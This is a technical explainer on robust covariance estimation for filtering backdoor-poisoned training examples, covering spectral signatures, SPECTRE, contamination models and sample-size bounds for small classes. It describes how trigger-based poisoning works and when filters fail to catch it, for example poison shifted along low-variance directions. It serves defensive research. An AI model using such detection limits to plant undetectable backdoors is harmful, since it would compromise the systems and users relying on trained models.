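# Robust covariance estimation for poison filtering when classes have few examples

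## Why a poison filter needs a covariance estimate, and how small classes are

Robust covariance estimation measures how variables vary together when someone may have tampered with part of the data. It is useful in machine-learning security because neural networks learn from training sets too large for anyone to check by hand, and an attacker who slips a few doctored examples into such a set can change how the trained network behaves. One way to find those examples is to record the network's internal activations for every training example and look for a small group that sits apart from the rest. How far apart a group must be to look suspicious depends on how much ordinary examples vary in each direction, which a covariance matrix describes. This matrix is hard to estimate because it can have millions of entries, some of the data used to estimate it come from the attacker, and a training set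 may hold only a few hundred examples of each class.

### Backdoor poisoning and filtering class by class

In a backdoor attack, doctored training examples teach the network to react to a trigger. Tran, Li and Mądry (2018) tested such attacks in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks* using CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. The attacker has access to the training data and knows the network's architecture and training method, but the user does the training. The attacker might take pictures of planes, change a single pixel in each, label them as birds and add them to the training set. With 250 such pictures, 5% of the target class, the trained networks gave the attacker's chosen label to close to 90% of the test images with the trigger. They kept their normal accuracy of 92–93% on clean test images, so ordinary testing does not reveal the attack.

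The filter that Tran and colleagues proposed works on representations. A representation is the vector of activations in one layer of the network, usually a late one, for one training example; its entries are also known as features. A single odd pixel is almost nothing in the image itself, and the same method failed on raw images. But the trigger is strong evidence for the label "bird" during training, so the network amplifies it, and the poisoned examples end up with a component in common. The procedure is short:

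1. Train the network on the whole set, poison included.
2. Take all examples with one label and subtract their mean representation.
3. Find the top principal direction, the unit vector v along which these centred representations have the largest variance.
4. Score each example by its squared projection on v.
5. Remove the highest scores, 1.5 times as many as the assumed maximum number of poisoned examples. Do the same for every other label, then retrain.

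Filtering one label at a time makes sense because all the poisoned examples carry the target label. That class contains a large clean group and a small poisoned one, and looking at it alone keeps differences between classes, such as birds and trucks, from obscuring the difference between the two groups.

Suppose a share ε of the class is poisoned and the poisoned group's mean lies a distance a from the clean mean. The two groups together then have extra variance of ε(1−ε)a² along the line between the means. This extra variance is the poison signature, and if it is large enough, it determines the top principal direction. Tran and colleagues prove that the score separates the two groups, up to a fraction ε of each, when a² ≥ 6σ²/ε, where σ² is an upper bound on the variance of either group in any direction. They did not try to optimise the constant 6. The condition is hard to meet mainly because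 σ² has to cover the direction in which the data vary most, even if the poison has shifted the mean along a different one.

Experiments show this weakness. In *SPECTRE*, Hayase, Kong and colleagues (2021) ran this filter against a one-pixel attack on a CIFAR-10 class with 5,000 clean examples. It caught 471 poisoned examples when there were 500, 103 when there were 250, and none when there were 125. With 125, the backdoor worked 63% of the time before filtering. The filter removed only clean images, and after retraining the backdoor worked 83% of the time.

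### A shift along a low-variance direction

The covariance matrix of d-dimensional data is a symmetric d × d table. Its diagonal holds the variance of each coordinate, and the other entries measure how pairs of coordinates vary together. Let Σ be the clean covariance, which is the covariance of the unpoisoned representations in a class. The variance of these representations along any unit vector u is uᵀΣu.

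In a two-dimensional example, the clean points have variance 10 horizontally (standard deviation about 3.2) and 0.01 vertically (standard deviation 0.1). Five per cent of the points are poison, with the same scatter but centred 1 unit higher, which is ten vertical standard deviations. Stretching the vertical axis would show two separate bands, but the filter has no basis for stretching it. The mixture has variance 10 horizontally and 0.01 + 0.0475 = 0.0575 vertically, so the top principal direction is horizontal, and the two groups overlap completely when projected onto it. Distance from the centre is no better as a score, because a clean point's squared distance averages about 10 and varies widely, while the shift adds only 1.

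Whitening removes the difference in scale. It multiplies every centred point by Σ^(−1/2), which divides it by the clean standard deviation along each principal axis of the clean data. The clean data then has variance 1 in every direction, and the poison sits 10 units up. The mixture's variance is 1 horizontally and 5.75 vertically, so the top principal direction is vertical and the score that failed before now separates the groups.

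Distance from the mean after whitening is the Mahalanobis distance; its square is (x−μ)ᵀΣ⁻¹(x−μ), with μ the clean mean. The separation Δ² is this squared distance for the mean of the poisoned examples, here 1/0.01 = 100. The condition of Tran and colleagues gives a sense of what whitening buys. On the raw data it asks for a squared shift of 6 × 10/0.05 = 1,200, and the actual one is 1. After whitening it asks for 120, and the actual one is 100. (The example still falls short, but with a constant this loose the gap means little.)

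Real representations often look like this. Hayase and colleagues plotted 125 poisoned examples among 5,000 clean ones and found that the two groups overlapped along the top principal direction but were well separated after whitening. They report that the signature commonly lies in low-variance directions, and that the unwhitened filter therefore failed under most of the attacks they tested. Some attacks leave a signature large enough to detect without whitening. When Tran and colleagues added doctored car images to the cat class, the class's largest singular value rose from about 1,017 to 1,884.

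After whitening the data, SPECTRE scores each example with a version of the quantum entropy (QUE) score from *Quantum Entropy Scoring for Fast Robust Mean Estimation and Improved Outlier Detection* (Dong, Hopkins and Li, 2019). The score is a weighted average of the example's squared coordinates along the principal directions of the whitened data. A direction with variance λ has weight proportional to exp(α(λ−1)/(λ_max−1)). At α = 0 the score is the squared norm divided by the number of dimensions, and as α grows it approaches the squared projection on the top direction. Hayase and colleagues set α = 4, which gives the top direction about 55 times the weight of a direction with variance 1. Each extreme missed more poisoned examples than QUE in at least one attack. Under a strong attack with 500 poisoned examples, the top projection missed 118 and QUE missed none. Under a weak attack with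 62, the squared norm missed 22 and QUE missed 5.

### Why the estimate has to be robust

So far we have assumed that Σ is known. In practice, the filter has only the mixture to estimate it from. In the two-dimensional example, even with unlimited data, the sample covariance of the mixture gives a vertical variance of 0.0575, while the clean value is 0.01. Whitening with it therefore divides the vertical coordinate by 0.24 instead of 0.1, which puts the poison 4.2 units from the clean mean instead of 10. Worse, the whitened mixture has variance exactly 1 in both directions, as any data set does when whitened with its own covariance. The filter then has no top direction to find and can use only each point's distance from the mean.

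The poison inflates the covariance estimate used to detect it, which shrinks the squared separation from Δ² to Δ²/(1 + ε(1−ε)Δ²). However far the attacker moves the poison, this value stays below 1/(ε(1−ε)), which is about 21 at ε = 0.05.

Hayase and colleagues measured the effect by leaving out parts of their method. All the variants below reduce the dimension first and use the QUE score at the end. The columns differ in the whitening step.

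| Attack | Poisoned examples | Removed, no whitening | Removed, sample covariance | Removed, robust covariance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One pixel | 500 | 471 | 471 | 500 |
| One pixel | 125 | 0 | 51 | 124 |
| Two periodic patterns | 500 | 457 | 407 | 493 |
| Two periodic patterns | 125 | 0 | 0 | 124 |
| Label-consistent (ℓ2) | 125 | 1 | 125 | 125 |

In the periodic attack, the trigger is a faint wave across the image. In the label-consistent attack, the attacker perturbs genuine members of the target class until they are hard to classify, then adds a patch, so no label looks wrong. Plain whitening did as well as robust whitening against the label-consistent attack, but did worse than no whitening against the two-pattern attack with 500 poisoned examples. Only the robust estimate worked across this set of attacks, though it has also failed. When the poisoned examples were dog images labeled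 as cats, with three different trigger pixels, SPECTRE found 1 of the 125, and the backdoor remained after retraining.

Discarding suspicious points first and estimating the covariance from the rest usually works poorly, as Dong and colleagues explain. In high dimensions, a typical outlier can have the same length as a typical clean point and lie about as far from its neighbours. The outliers bias the mean and the covariance only as a group, so checking points one at a time misses them.

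An estimator is robust if its error stays bounded when a fraction ε of the data is arbitrary. Proving such a bound requires a model of what the attacker may do, and two such models are standard.

*Recent Advances in Algorithmic High-Dimensional Robust Statistics* (Diakonikolas and Kane, 2019) defines **strong contamination** as follows. An adversary inspects n independent points drawn from the clean distribution and replaces up to εn of them with arbitrary points. The estimator receives only the resulting set.

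Under **Huber contamination**, every point comes independently from the mixture (1−ε)P + εQ, where P is the clean distribution and Q is a noise distribution that the adversary chooses without seeing the draws. This adversary can add bad points but cannot delete good ones.

According to *Robust Signal Detection with Quadratically Convex Orthosymmetric Constraints* (2023), Huber's model fixes only the expected number of bad points, εn, and does not cap the actual number. In a class of 500 examples with ε = 0.05, the expected number is 25 with a standard deviation of about 5, so 35 poisoned examples would be unlikely but plausible. Strong contamination allows at most 25.

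More data does not drive the error to zero in either model. Diakonikolas and Kane show this for the mean of a Gaussian with known covariance, even under Huber contamination. If two Gaussians have means a distance of order ε apart, the adversary can choose a noise distribution for each that makes the two mixtures identical, so no estimator can tell which Gaussian was the clean one. *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026), a review of the field, calls Huber's model "quite pessimistic" for this reason.

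Backdoor poisoning falls somewhere between Huber's model and strong contamination. The attacker adds examples and leaves the clean ones in place, as in Huber's model, but has also seen the training data and can choose the poison accordingly, which Huber's model doesn't allow. Strong contamination is the safer assumption, though it isn't a perfect fit either. In both models, the clean points are drawn before the attacker has any influence on them, but here the network that produces the representations has trained on the poison, so the attack may shift the clean representations a little.

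ε is the number of poisoned examples divided by the total number of examples in the class. Hayase and colleagues divide by the number of clean examples instead, so their 5% (250 poisoned examples and 5,000 clean ones) would be 4.8% under the definition used here.

### How large real classes are

SPECTRE's setting has 5,000 clean examples per class, which is plenty by the standards of image classification, and representations with 4,096 dimensions. Hayase and colleagues still considered this too little data for a robust covariance estimate in all 4,096 dimensions, so they first project the representations onto fewer dimensions.

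Many data sets have far fewer examples per class. CIFAR-100 has 500 training images in each of its 100 classes, according to Krizhevsky's *The CIFAR-10 dataset*, the official page for both CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, also has 500 for each of its 200 classes, according to Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for tiny-imagenet*. The full 1,000-class ImageNet challenge set has more images in total, but its classes are not much larger. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014) lists 1,281,167 training images for the 2012–14 editions, with 732 to 1,300 per class.

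Each layer of a language model passes on a long vector for each token. The length of this vector, called the hidden dimension, is 4,096 for the smaller model in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), 7,168 for the larger, and 5,120 for the newer model in *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026). Someone who fine-tunes such a model to sort text into categories, with a few hundred texts per category, has a lower ratio of examples per class to dimensions than any of the image sets.

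The next table divides class sizes by three widths. The ratios are simple arithmetic, and no one has run experiments on most of the pairings. The last column gives the ratio for a text data set with classes of the same size.

| Examples in the class | per dimension, d = 1,000 | per dimension, d = 4,096 | per dimension, d = 7,168 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 (CIFAR-10) | 5.0 | 1.22 | 0.70 |
| 1,300 (largest ImageNet class) | 1.3 | 0.32 | 0.18 |
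| 732 (smallest ImageNet class) | 0.73 | 0.18 | 0.10 |
| 500 (CIFAR-100, Tiny ImageNet) | 0.50 | 0.12 | 0.07 |

### The running example

The calculations below use one invented class, with the size of a CIFAR-100 class and a fairly modest width. It has n = 500 examples, 25 of them poisoned (ε = 0.05), in d = 1,000 dimensions. The clean representations have variance 10 in 50 directions, 0.1 in 450 and 0.01 in the remaining 500, so the first 50 directions account for 91% of the total variance of 550. The poisoned examples have the same covariance as the clean ones, but their mean is a distance a = 1 from the clean mean, along one of the directions with variance 0.01.

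Along that direction this is the two-dimensional example again. The separation is Δ² = 1/0.01 = 100 and the signature is 0.05 × 0.95 × 1² = 0.0475, nearly five times the clean variance there but about 210 times smaller than the variance in the top directions. If the clean data are Gaussian, one can work out what each score would achieve:

- **Top projection, no whitening.** The top direction lies among the 50 large ones and has nothing to do with the shift. Removing the 37 highest scores catches about 2 of the 25 poisoned examples, the same as removing 37 at random.
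- **Squared norm, no whitening.** Clean examples average 550 with a standard deviation of about 100. The shift adds 1.
- **Squared norm, whitened with the true Σ.** Clean examples average 1,000 with a standard deviation of about 45. The shift adds 100, which is noticeable, though the groups still overlap.
- **Projection on the shift direction, whitened with the true Σ.** The two groups are ten standard deviations apart and the filter could remove all the poison without touching a clean example.

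The last two lines assume the true Σ, and the last also assumes that the filter is given the direction. In practice, the filter has only the examples in the class. A symmetric 1,000 × 1,000 matrix has 1,000 × 1,001/2 = 500,500 free entries. In the running example, 500 examples with 1,000 coordinates each supply 500,000 numbers, or slightly less than one per free entry, and 25,000 of those numbers come from the attacker. The clean examples in SPECTRE's CIFAR-10 class supply about 2.4 per free entry. The known efficient estimators with guarantees need the number of examples, not the total count of numbers, to grow roughly as d².

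## How many examples a robust covariance estimate needs

How fast the required number of examples grows depends on how one measures the estimate's error, on the poison fraction ε, and on whether the estimator must be efficient, meaning that its running time grows at most polynomially with n and d. The rate can be as low as d or as high as d²/ε². In the running example, 500 examples in 1,000 dimensions are half of what one needs at the lowest rate and about a millionth of what one needs at the highest.

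### Two measures of error

Let Σ be the true clean covariance and Σ̂ its estimate. We can compare them using the matrix M = Σ^(−1/2)Σ̂Σ^(−1/2), which is the identity matrix I if the estimate is perfect.

The **relative spectral error** is the largest distance between 1 and any eigenvalue of M. If this error is 0.1, Σ̂ estimates the clean variance to within 10% in every direction.

The **relative Frobenius error** is the square root of the sum of all squared entries of M − I. It combines the errors in all directions, so it is never smaller than the relative spectral error and can be up to √d times as large. An estimate that is 10% too high in each of 1,000 directions has a relative spectral error of 0.1 and a relative Frobenius error of 3.2.

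A poison filter mostly needs the first measure, the relative spectral error, to be small. If that error is at most 0.1, whitening with Σ̂ instead of Σ changes the separation in the running example from 100 to somewhere between 91 and 111, which hardly affects what the filter can detect.

Relative Frobenius and spectral error require different numbers of examples even when nobody tampers with the data. After whitening by Σ, a sample covariance has d² entries, each wrong by about 1/√n, so the squared errors add up to about d²/n. Reaching a relative Frobenius error of γ therefore takes about d²/γ² clean examples, and no estimator improves on that rate, according to *The Sample Complexity of Robust Covariance Testing* (Diakonikolas and Kane, 2021). Reaching a relative spectral error of α takes only about d/α² clean examples, according to *Statistical Query Lower Bounds for Robust Estimation of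 High-Dimensional Gaussians* (Diakonikolas, Kane and Stewart, 2017).

Poison puts a lower limit on both errors, as it does on the error of the mean. An attacker who controls a share ε of the examples can keep the relative spectral error at order ε.

### The standard efficient method

The usual efficient method turns covariance estimation into mean estimation. If x is a random vector with mean zero and covariance Σ, then the average of the d × d matrix xxᵀ is Σ. One can write each xxᵀ as a vector with d² entries and use the same principle as the filter of Tran and colleagues: a small group that shifts the mean also adds variance. Getting a mean of zero is easy. Take the examples in pairs and replace each pair by its difference divided by √2, which has mean zero and covariance Σ. (This halves the number of points and nearly doubles the poison fraction, from 5% to about 9.75% in the running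 example, because one poisoned member spoils a pair.)

The method then runs as follows:

1. Average xxᵀ over the remaining points to get Σ̂, and whiten every point: y = Σ̂^(−1/2)x.
2. Treat each yyᵀ as a vector with d² entries. Projecting it on a direction in that larger space means computing yᵀAy, where A is a symmetric matrix whose squared entries sum to 1.
3. Find the A for which yᵀAy has the largest variance. For clean Gaussian data, correctly whitened, this variance is exactly 2 whatever A is.
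4. If the largest variance is close to 2, stop and return Σ̂.
5. Otherwise remove the points whose yᵀAy lies furthest from the average, and go back to step 1.

Suppose the poison has shifted the average of yᵀAy by δ for some A. The poisoned points make up only a share ε of the data, so their values must lie about δ/ε away from the rest, which adds roughly ε(δ/ε)² = δ²/ε to the variance. This excess variance is the poison signature again, now in products of coordinates. When the method stops, the excess variance is small for every A, so δ is too. The largest δ over all A is a Frobenius error, which is why guarantees for this method use that measure.

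The method can find poison even in data whitened with their own covariance. Such data have the same variance in every direction, but the poison can still show up in their fourth moments. In the running example, with unlimited data and a known clean mean, suppose A picks out the squared coordinate along the shift. After whitening with the contaminated covariance, the variance of that squared coordinate is about 14, compared with 2 for clean data. Once the method has removed some of the poison, Σ̂ improves and the excess over 2 grows.

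Fourth-moment estimates are very noisy when data is limited. After whitening, an ordinary clean point y in d dimensions has a squared length of about d, so yyᵀ, seen as a vector, has a squared length of about d². If A points in the direction of that vector, this one point contributes about d²/n to the variance. That is 1,000,000/500 = 2,000 in the running example, while the poison produces a variance of only about 500 in its own direction, even after whitening with the true Σ. Every clean example therefore looks more suspicious than the attack, and step 5 would remove clean data. A single clean point's contribution falls to order 1 when n reaches about d², a million examples here, and from then on a large variance is evidence of poison.

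According to *A fast and slightly robust covariance estimator* (Duchi, Haque and Kuditipudi, 2025), polynomial-time estimators that need on the order of d² examples for a small relative Frobenius error date back to work published in 2016.

### The theorem behind SPECTRE

Hayase and colleagues rely on a theorem of this kind. It assumes that the clean data are Gaussian and the attacker controls a share ε of the sample. With on the order of d²/ε² examples, times logarithmic factors, there is at least a 9/10 probability that the estimator returns a covariance whose relative Frobenius error is of order ε log(1/ε). At ε = 0.05, that is about 0.15 times an unstated constant. The theorem also gives an estimate of the mean with error of order ε√log(1/ε).

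They describe this number of examples as what robust estimation requires, but the theorem shows only that it is sufficient for Gaussian data. The theorem does not cover smaller samples or other distributions.

Much of the required number of examples also has little to do with the attacker. Even with clean data, a relative Frobenius error of ε requires about d²/ε² examples, by the rate d²/γ² with γ = ε. A constant error such as 1/2 requires only order d² examples, even with poison. In 1,000 dimensions, accepting this larger error lowers the figure from 400 million to one million. Lowering it further requires giving up the Frobenius measure, which is reasonable because whitening needs only a small relative spectral error.

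### Relative spectral error: d or d²

For relative spectral error, on the order of d examples are enough if running time does not matter. *SoS Certificates for Sparse Singular Values and Their Applications* (Diakonikolas, Hopkins and colleagues, 2024) credits this result to Chen, Gao and Ren. Robust estimation is easy in one dimension, because the median of |uᵀx| gives a good idea of the clean variance along a direction u, and 5% of poison barely moves it. The estimator then has to find a matrix that agrees with these estimates in all directions. The number of directions to consider is exponential in d, but the chance of a bad estimate in any one of them shrinks exponentially with n, so an n somewhat larger than d is enough to make all the estimates reliable. However, the search has to visit exponentially many directions, which is infeasible at d = 1,000.

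All known efficient algorithms need more examples when ε is a constant, and Diakonikolas, Kane and Stewart give a reason to think this is unavoidable. Their result concerns statistical-query (SQ) algorithms. Such an algorithm submits a bounded function and receives the function's average over the contaminated distribution, accurate to within a tolerance τ, without ever handling individual examples. Answering one query from real data takes about 1/τ² examples. Spectral methods, moment methods and expectation maximisation all fit this description.

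The theorem has a free parameter c between 0 and 1/6. An SQ algorithm that estimates Σ to within a factor of 2 in every direction needs either a number of queries that grows like 2^(d^(c/3)), or a query so precise that answering it takes about d^(2−5c) examples, which is nearly d² when c is close to 0. The theorem assumes a poison fraction of at most c/ln d, which shrinks slowly as d grows, but the bound also applies to larger fractions because an attacker can leave part of the budget unused. The bound holds even under Huber contamination.

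#### How the hidden direction works

The proof uses d-dimensional data that are standard Gaussian in every direction orthogonal to a hidden direction v. Along v, the clean points have variance σ² < 1, and the poison forms two equal clumps with variance 1, centred at +m and −m.

With ε = 0.05, σ² = 0.2 and m = 3.9, the mixture along v has mean 0, no skew, and variance 0.95 × 0.2 + 0.05 × (1 + 3.9²) = 1, the same as a standard Gaussian. The poison makes up the variance that the clean data lack. But the clean variance along v is a fifth of what it is in other directions, so an estimator that is correct to within a factor of 2 has to find v. The poison is easy to detect once v is known, because each clump lies nearly nine clean standard deviations from the centre. The lowest moment along v that differs from the Gaussian's is the fourth, which is about 16 instead of 3.

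Trying directions at random does not help, because two random unit vectors in d dimensions have an inner product of only about 1/√d, and data projected onto the wrong direction look almost perfectly Gaussian. The proof quantifies this using the correlation between the data distributions for two candidate directions v and v′. When the first three moments match those of a Gaussian, the correlation is of order (v·v′)⁴, or about 1/d². An SQ algorithm needs roughly the inverse of that, d² examples, before one query can rule out more than a few of the exponentially many candidates. If the attacker had matched the mean but not the variance, the correlation would be about 1/d and order d examples would be enough.

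#### What such bounds prove

A statistical query (SQ) lower bound holds for every SQ algorithm, without relying on any unproven assumption. It limits running time at a given precision but does not raise the number of examples that estimation needs in principle. Diakonikolas, Kane and Stewart note that a simple SQ algorithm succeeds with order d examples, though it takes exponential time.

Low-degree bounds, a second kind of evidence, cover tests that compute a low-degree polynomial in the entries of the data and compare the result with a threshold. These tests include many spectral methods, according to *On efficient robust regression with subquadratic samples* (Adil, Błasiok and colleagues, 2026).

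Neither kind of bound rules out an efficient algorithm of some other type, and one exists for a special case of a related problem, finding a sparse vector hidden in a random subspace. Low-degree bounds predict a limit for that problem too. But Diakonikolas, Hopkins and colleagues mention that if the vector's non-zero entries are all +1 or −1, an algorithm for reducing lattice bases finds it efficiently far beyond that limit. The algorithm relies on very special structure, and nobody has found anything similar for covariance estimation.

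The SQ theorem is also asymptotic. With c = 0.1, an algorithm must either make a query precise enough to need about d^1.5 examples or make on the order of 2^(d^0.033) queries. At d = 1,000, the exponent d^0.033 is only about 1.3. The theorem therefore describes how the requirement grows in very high dimensions but gives no usable figure for a class of the size considered here.

### A bound that holds for every algorithm

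For the Frobenius measure, Diakonikolas and Kane prove a lower bound of order d² examples that holds for all algorithms, including slow ones. The bound applies even to testing, from data under Huber contamination, whether Σ is the identity matrix or differs from it by more than 1/2 in Frobenius norm. Without contamination, this test needs only order d examples, while estimating Σ needs order d². With any constant fraction of contamination, however small, the test needs order d² examples too.

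In their construction, 90% of the data are clean and have covariance I + A, where A is a random symmetric matrix with zeros on the diagonal. The other 10% are poison with covariance I − 9A. The average covariance is then 0.9(I + A) + 0.1(I − 9A) = I. The poison cancels the clean data's deviation from the identity in all directions at once, rather than only along the hidden direction as before.

If the data were unusual only along a single direction, an exhaustive search would find that direction with order d examples. A symmetric matrix has about d²/2 free entries, so there are far more candidates for A than for a single direction. For two independent random matrices A and B, the overlap tr(AB) is about 1/d. In the proof's comparison of the two contaminated distributions, the terms proportional to this overlap cancel because the average covariance is the identity. The remaining terms are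 of order 1/d², and detecting an effect of that size takes about d² examples.

The result is less worrying for a poison filter than it sounds. A has entries of size 1/d, so its Frobenius norm is about 1 but its largest eigenvalue is only about 2/√d. In 1,000 dimensions, the clean variance in every direction is therefore within about 6% of 1, and an error that small does no harm in whitening. The theorem shows that any algorithm needs d² examples to meet the strict measure. For the measure that whitening needs, the case for d² depends on evidence about efficient algorithms, and that evidence changes when ε is small.

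### Smaller poison fractions

Efficient algorithms for relative spectral error rely on the fact that no small subset of clean data accounts for much of the variance in any direction. If an algorithm can verify this for subsets containing a fraction ε of the examples, then any small group with a large influence on the covariance must contain poison. The algorithm cannot check every subset in every direction, so it computes an upper bound on the variance that any such subset can account for.

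The older bound uses fourth moments. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the variance that a fraction ε of the points contributes along v is at most √ε times the square root of the average of (vᵀy)⁴ over all points. An efficient calculation shows that this average is at most of order 1 + d²/n for every v. The subset's contribution is therefore small once n is well above εd², which is what the best efficient algorithms before 2024 required. The actual contribution is already small when n is well above d. The fourth-moment bound overestimates it because a single ordinary point can raise the average to d²/n, the same noise that makes the standard method fail in the running example.

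Diakonikolas, Hopkins and colleagues replace the fourth moments with a sharper bound. They raise the covariance matrix of the subset to a high power p. The trace of the resulting matrix is a sum over closed chains of inner products, in which each point is paired with the next and the last with the first. A direct bound on this sum fails because a few large, simple components dominate it. They separate these components, treat them as smaller versions of the same problem, and bound the remainder by the eigenvalues of specially built matrices. Their estimator achieves a relative spectral error of about 0.1 with roughly ε²d² + d examples.

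The number of examples depends on a parameter s > 0, and a smaller s reduces that number but increases the running time. The estimator takes ε²d^(2+2s) + d^(1+s) examples, times logarithmic factors, and its running time is n to a power proportional to 1/s. With s = 0.1, the running example would need about 12,000 examples instead of 3,500, and the running time would be n to some multiple of the tenth power. That is polynomial, but too slow to be practical on a training set.

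A low-degree bound suggests that efficient algorithms cannot do much better than ε²d² + d examples. A variant of the hidden direction that Adil and colleagues describe shows where the ε² comes from. In this variant, the clean data have no variance along v, and the poison restores the total to 1. The poison, which makes up a share ε of the points, then needs a variance of about 1/ε along v, and the fourth moment along v becomes about 3/ε, which is 60 when ε = 0.05 and 300 when ε = 0.01. Rarer poison has to lie further out to do the same damage, so it can be detected with fewer examples.

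When ε is well below 1/√d, the term ε²d² drops below d and robustness requires almost no extra examples. In 1,000 dimensions, 1/√d is 0.032, or 16 poisoned examples in a class of 500. The running example has 25, slightly above this threshold.

#### A faster estimator for few poisoned examples

Duchi and colleagues designed an estimator for this regime that needs about d examples and runs much faster. It splits the data into two halves and discards any point that is extremely long when whitened with the covariance of the other half. It then marks both points in any pair with a large inner product after whitening as suspicious. If the suspicious points contribute little variance in every direction, it returns the covariance of all remaining points. Otherwise, it finds the direction in which they contribute the most variance and randomly removes suspicious points with probability proportional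 to their squared projection on that direction. Under the conditions of their theorem, each round removes more poisoned points than clean ones on average, and the final relative spectral error is at most 1/2.

The inner products explain the limit on ε. To distort the covariance in some direction, poisoned points that make up a share ε of the data need squared projections of about 1/ε on that direction. As a result, many of these points have inner products of at least 1/ε with each other. Two unrelated clean points have an inner product of about √d. The test can separate the two cases only if 1/ε is much larger than √d, but in the running example 1/ε is 20 and √d is 32. Duchi and colleagues write that above this limit their estimator "fails catastrophically". With only 500 examples, the estimator would fail before reaching this test, because each half would have 250 points, and their covariance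 has no variance in at least 750 of the 1,000 dimensions.

The limit is stricter for heavy-tailed data. If only the fourth moments are bounded, the poison fraction has to stay below about d^(−3/4), which allows two poisoned examples in a class of 500. Duchi and colleagues say it is an open question whether an efficient estimator can handle larger poison fractions in such data with fewer than order d² examples. This is relevant to representations, since Hayase and colleagues mention heavy-tailed directions as one reason robust estimation can go wrong in practice.

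### Skipping the covariance estimate

One could try to avoid the problem by using an efficient robust mean estimator, which needs only order d examples and doesn't estimate Σ. Its Euclidean error is about √ε times the largest clean standard deviation. In the worst case, the whole error lies along the direction with the smallest clean standard deviation, so the guarantee in Mahalanobis distance becomes √(εκ), where the condition number κ is the largest clean variance divided by the smallest.

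In the running example, κ = 10/0.01 = 1,000 and εκ = 50, so the estimated mean could be off by about 7 clean standard deviations. With ε²d² + d examples, the estimator of Diakonikolas, Hopkins and colleagues reduces this error to order √ε, or about 0.22 standard deviations, regardless of κ.

The figure of 7 is also the largest shift in the mean, in clean standard deviations, that a filter without whitening can miss. Ignoring constants, it can miss points shifted by up to a = √(10/0.05) ≈ 14, or 141 clean standard deviations along a direction with variance 0.01. Shifting 5% of the data that far moves the mean by 7 standard deviations. The attack in the running example moves the plain average by only half a standard deviation, so here the guarantee allows a larger error than not filtering at all. Even with a good estimate of the mean, the filter would still lack the clean variances.

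The best evidence on whether the √(εκ) penalty is avoidable comes from regression. Adil and colleagues study data of the form y = ⟨x, β⟩ + noise, where x is Gaussian with unknown covariance and the attacker may change a share ε of the examples. Methods that skip covariance estimation typically improve their guess for β by following a robustly averaged gradient. In directions where x varies little, the true gradient is small and errors caused by the poison can exceed it, so the guarantees get worse as κ grows.

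They prove three results:

- If εκ is at most a small constant, an almost linear-time algorithm achieves an error of order √(εκ), in units of the noise, from about d/ε⁴ examples. An earlier algorithm with the same error and the same condition needed order d²/ε³.
- In that same regime, an efficient SQ algorithm with a smaller error than √(εκ) needs queries that take about d² examples to answer, apart from factors that depend on ε and κ.
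- If εκ is large, a low-degree bound suggests that efficient algorithms need about min(dε²κ², ε²d²) examples to do substantially better than always guessing β = 0.

These results offer little help for the running example. With κ = 1,000, keeping εκ below 1 requires ε below 0.001, which is less than one poisoned example in 500. The rate d/ε⁴ is linear in d, but at ε = 0.05 the factor 1/ε⁴ is 160,000, which gives 160 million examples. The smaller of the two terms in the third result is ε²d² = 2,500, the same as the leading term for covariance estimation, so skipping the covariance doesn't seem to reduce the number of examples needed at this condition number.

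Regression differs from finding poison, so these results are evidence about poison filtering only by analogy. Adil and colleagues note a parallel with mean estimation, where the error of methods that use on the order of d examples also grows like √(εκ). But for mean estimation, an efficient algorithm still gives a guarantee when εκ is well above 1.

### The rates side by side

The next table applies the rates with ε = 0.05, for the full 1,000 dimensions and for a projection to k = 50. It ignores constants, logarithmic factors, and the extra powers of d in the fourth row. "Constant" error means a fixed value such as 0.1 or 1/2.

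| Rate | What it gives | d = 1,000 | k = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| d²/ε² | Relative Frobenius error of order ε log(1/ε), efficient | 400,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| d² | Constant relative Frobenius error, efficient | 1,000,000 | 2,500 |
| εd² | Constant relative spectral error, efficient algorithms before 2024 | 50,000 | 125 |
| ε²d² + d | Constant relative spectral error, efficient but very slow (Diakonikolas, Hopkins and colleagues) | 3,500 | 56 |
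| d | Constant relative spectral error, by exhaustive search, or by the fast estimator of Duchi and colleagues if ε is well below 1/√d | 1,000 | 50 |

A class of 500 examples is smaller than every figure in the column for 1,000 dimensions, including the last, which would apply even if all the examples were clean. In 50 dimensions, three of the five figures drop below 500. The limit 1/√k also rises to 0.14, so a poison fraction of 0.05 is now below it, though not by much. All this assumes that the projection keeps the direction in which the poison lies.

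The constants matter at this scale. For clean Gaussian data with n examples in k dimensions, the relative spectral error of the ordinary sample covariance is about (1 + √(k/n))² − 1. With 500 examples in 50 dimensions, the error is 0.73. Reducing it to 0.5 takes about 1,000 examples, and reducing it to 0.1 takes about 21,000, even though the rate in the table is 50.

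## What goes wrong when a small class is whitened with its own sample covariance

The simplest approach is to whiten the class with its ordinary sample covariance, computed with the poison included. Let x̄ be the mean of the n examples xᵢ. The sample covariance S is the sum of (xᵢ − x̄)(xᵢ − x̄)ᵀ over all examples, divided by n − 1, and the squared distance of example i from the mean is Dᵢ² = (xᵢ − x̄)ᵀS⁻¹(xᵢ − x̄). Some of the problems with this approach would disappear in a larger class, but others would remain even with unlimited data.

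### Every example is equally far away

After subtracting the mean, 500 examples in 1,000 dimensions vary in at most 499 directions. The sample covariance S has zero variance in all the others, so it has no inverse. This happens even if the true variances are all well above zero. *Reviving pseudo-inverses* (2024), which studies substitutes for the inverse, assumes that they are, so it names lack of data as the only source of the problem.

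The usual substitute for the inverse is the pseudoinverse S⁺, which inverts the non-zero variances and leaves the zeros at zero. The code then runs, but it returns the same distance for every example.

To see why, write the centred examples as the rows of an n × d matrix X, so that S = XᵀX/(n−1). The squared distances are the diagonal entries of (n−1)P, where P = X(XᵀX)⁺Xᵀ. This P is the orthogonal projection onto the space spanned by the columns of X. Every column sums to zero, because we subtracted the mean, so the columns lie in the (n−1)-dimensional space of vectors whose entries sum to zero. If n is at most d + 1 and the points are in general position (no accidental linear dependencies), the columns span that whole space. P is then I − 11ᵀ/n, where 1 is a vector of n ones, whatever the data were. Its diagonal entries are all 1 − 1/n, which gives

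Dᵢ² = (n−1)(1 − 1/n) = (n−1)²/n.

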